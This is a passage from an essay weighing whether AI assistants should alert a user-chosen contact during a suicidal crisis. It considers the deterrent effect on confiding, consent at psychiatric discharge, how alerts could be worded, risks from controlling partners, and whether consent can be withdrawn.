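The evidence from chatbot users is similar but more limited. Many reluctant Koko users feared a call to the police, and one person in the interviews Kahlon's group described had begun to censor what they wrote. No published study appears to have measured how many people hold back when they know an assistant may alert someone.

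A little arithmetic shows what such a study would need to find. Let *a* be the average benefit of telling an assistant that alerts nobody, *m* the extra benefit if it may send an alert, and *x* the share of people who would stop confiding in it as a result. Alerts do more good than harm overall if

(1 − x)(a + m) > a, which is the same as m / a > x / (1 − x).

In Ford's trial, explaining the exceptions to confidentiality cut the share of participants willing to return from 72% to 62%, a relative fall of about 14%. If the same share of users stopped confiding in an assistant, alerts would have to increase the benefit of confiding by at least 16% for the remaining users to make up for the loss. If half stopped, alerts would have to double the benefit. This calculation assumes that everyone benefits equally from confiding, so it underestimates the increase needed if the people who stop are the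 ones in most danger.

People who disagree about monitoring may be disagreeing about *a*, the value of a private conversation with an assistant. If the conversation calms someone and prepares them to tell a friend, it is worth a lot, and losing even a few such conversations is a serious loss. If it mostly replaces telling a friend, as Sophie Rottenberg's mother fears it did for her daughter, *a* may be close to zero or even negative, and almost any alert that reached the right person would be an improvement. The accounts that Ajmani's group collected suggest that many people do benefit, but few of those people were actively suicidal.

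Secret monitoring would let people keep speaking freely only until the first unexpected alert. After that, users would have good reason to distrust any assurance of privacy, even a true one. Asking for consent is better, because the possibility of an alert then affects only the people who chose it. Other users can speak freely, provided they know and believe that the assistant will not alert anyone about them.

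### Asking around the time of discharge

The obvious time to ask someone leaving hospital for this consent is while they and the ward staff are making a safety plan. The plan already lists people to ask for help, so a clinician who knows something about the patient's relationships can help them choose a contact from that list. This would supply the human judgement that Lockman finds missing from the app. The patient can also speak to the contact before the invitation arrives, as OpenAI recommends.

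Psychiatry has long used agreements of this kind. In an advance statement, a patient records how they want staff to treat them in a future crisis, and often whom to call. De Jong and colleagues (2016) pooled randomised trials of such statements in *Interventions to Reduce Compulsory Psychiatric Admissions* and found that compulsory admissions were 23% less common among patients who had one (95% confidence interval 2% to 40%). This shows that choices made in calmer times can still be useful in a crisis, but it is weak evidence for an alert from a chatbot, because the trials involved clinicians who could act on the statements.

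But the day of discharge may not be calm. Almost half of the patients about to leave psychiatric units in Alberta reported suicidal thoughts. People who are packing, collecting tablets and waiting for a lift may also sign whatever they are given, and some may think they have to agree before they can go home. Staff should make clear that refusing has no effect on discharge or treatment. Better still, they could raise the idea on the ward and let the patient decide at home.

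An assistant could ask as well, once a user has mentioned a recent discharge and seems steady. The user might agree to something like this:

"If I write something that suggests I may act on suicidal thoughts, tell my sister I need a call. Don't tell her what I wrote. Ask me again in three months whether I still want this."

That wording reveals less than OpenAI's alert, which mentions suicide. Some people would prefer that, but a sister who doesn't know how serious things are might wait until the weekend to ring. The user should be able to choose between the two messages after hearing about this risk.

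Choosing the wrong contact could do more harm than choosing none. A controlling partner might press the user to choose them, then use an alert to justify taking the user's phone or keeping the user at home. Staff should therefore discuss the choice with the user alone. Even a good contact may move abroad, fall ill or stop speaking to the user. A user who already feels like a burden could take a declined or ignored invitation very badly, which is another reason to talk to the prospective contact before sending one.

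The hardest case is a user who agreed in March that the assistant could contact their sister in a crisis, but who begs it not to tell anyone when a crisis comes in May. Holding them to the earlier decision respects what they wanted when they were well, and it may be exactly what they asked for. But people are entitled to change their minds, and the sister may have become part of the problem. A 24-hour delay before a contact could be removed would protect some users from a decision they would regret, but it would leave others exposed to someone they are trying to get away from.

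On balance, removal should take effect immediately. The assistant can ask whether the user would like someone else to know instead, and keep offering human help if the user is in danger. A user who wants a more binding arrangement can make one with their clinic, where staff who know them can find out why if they change their mind.
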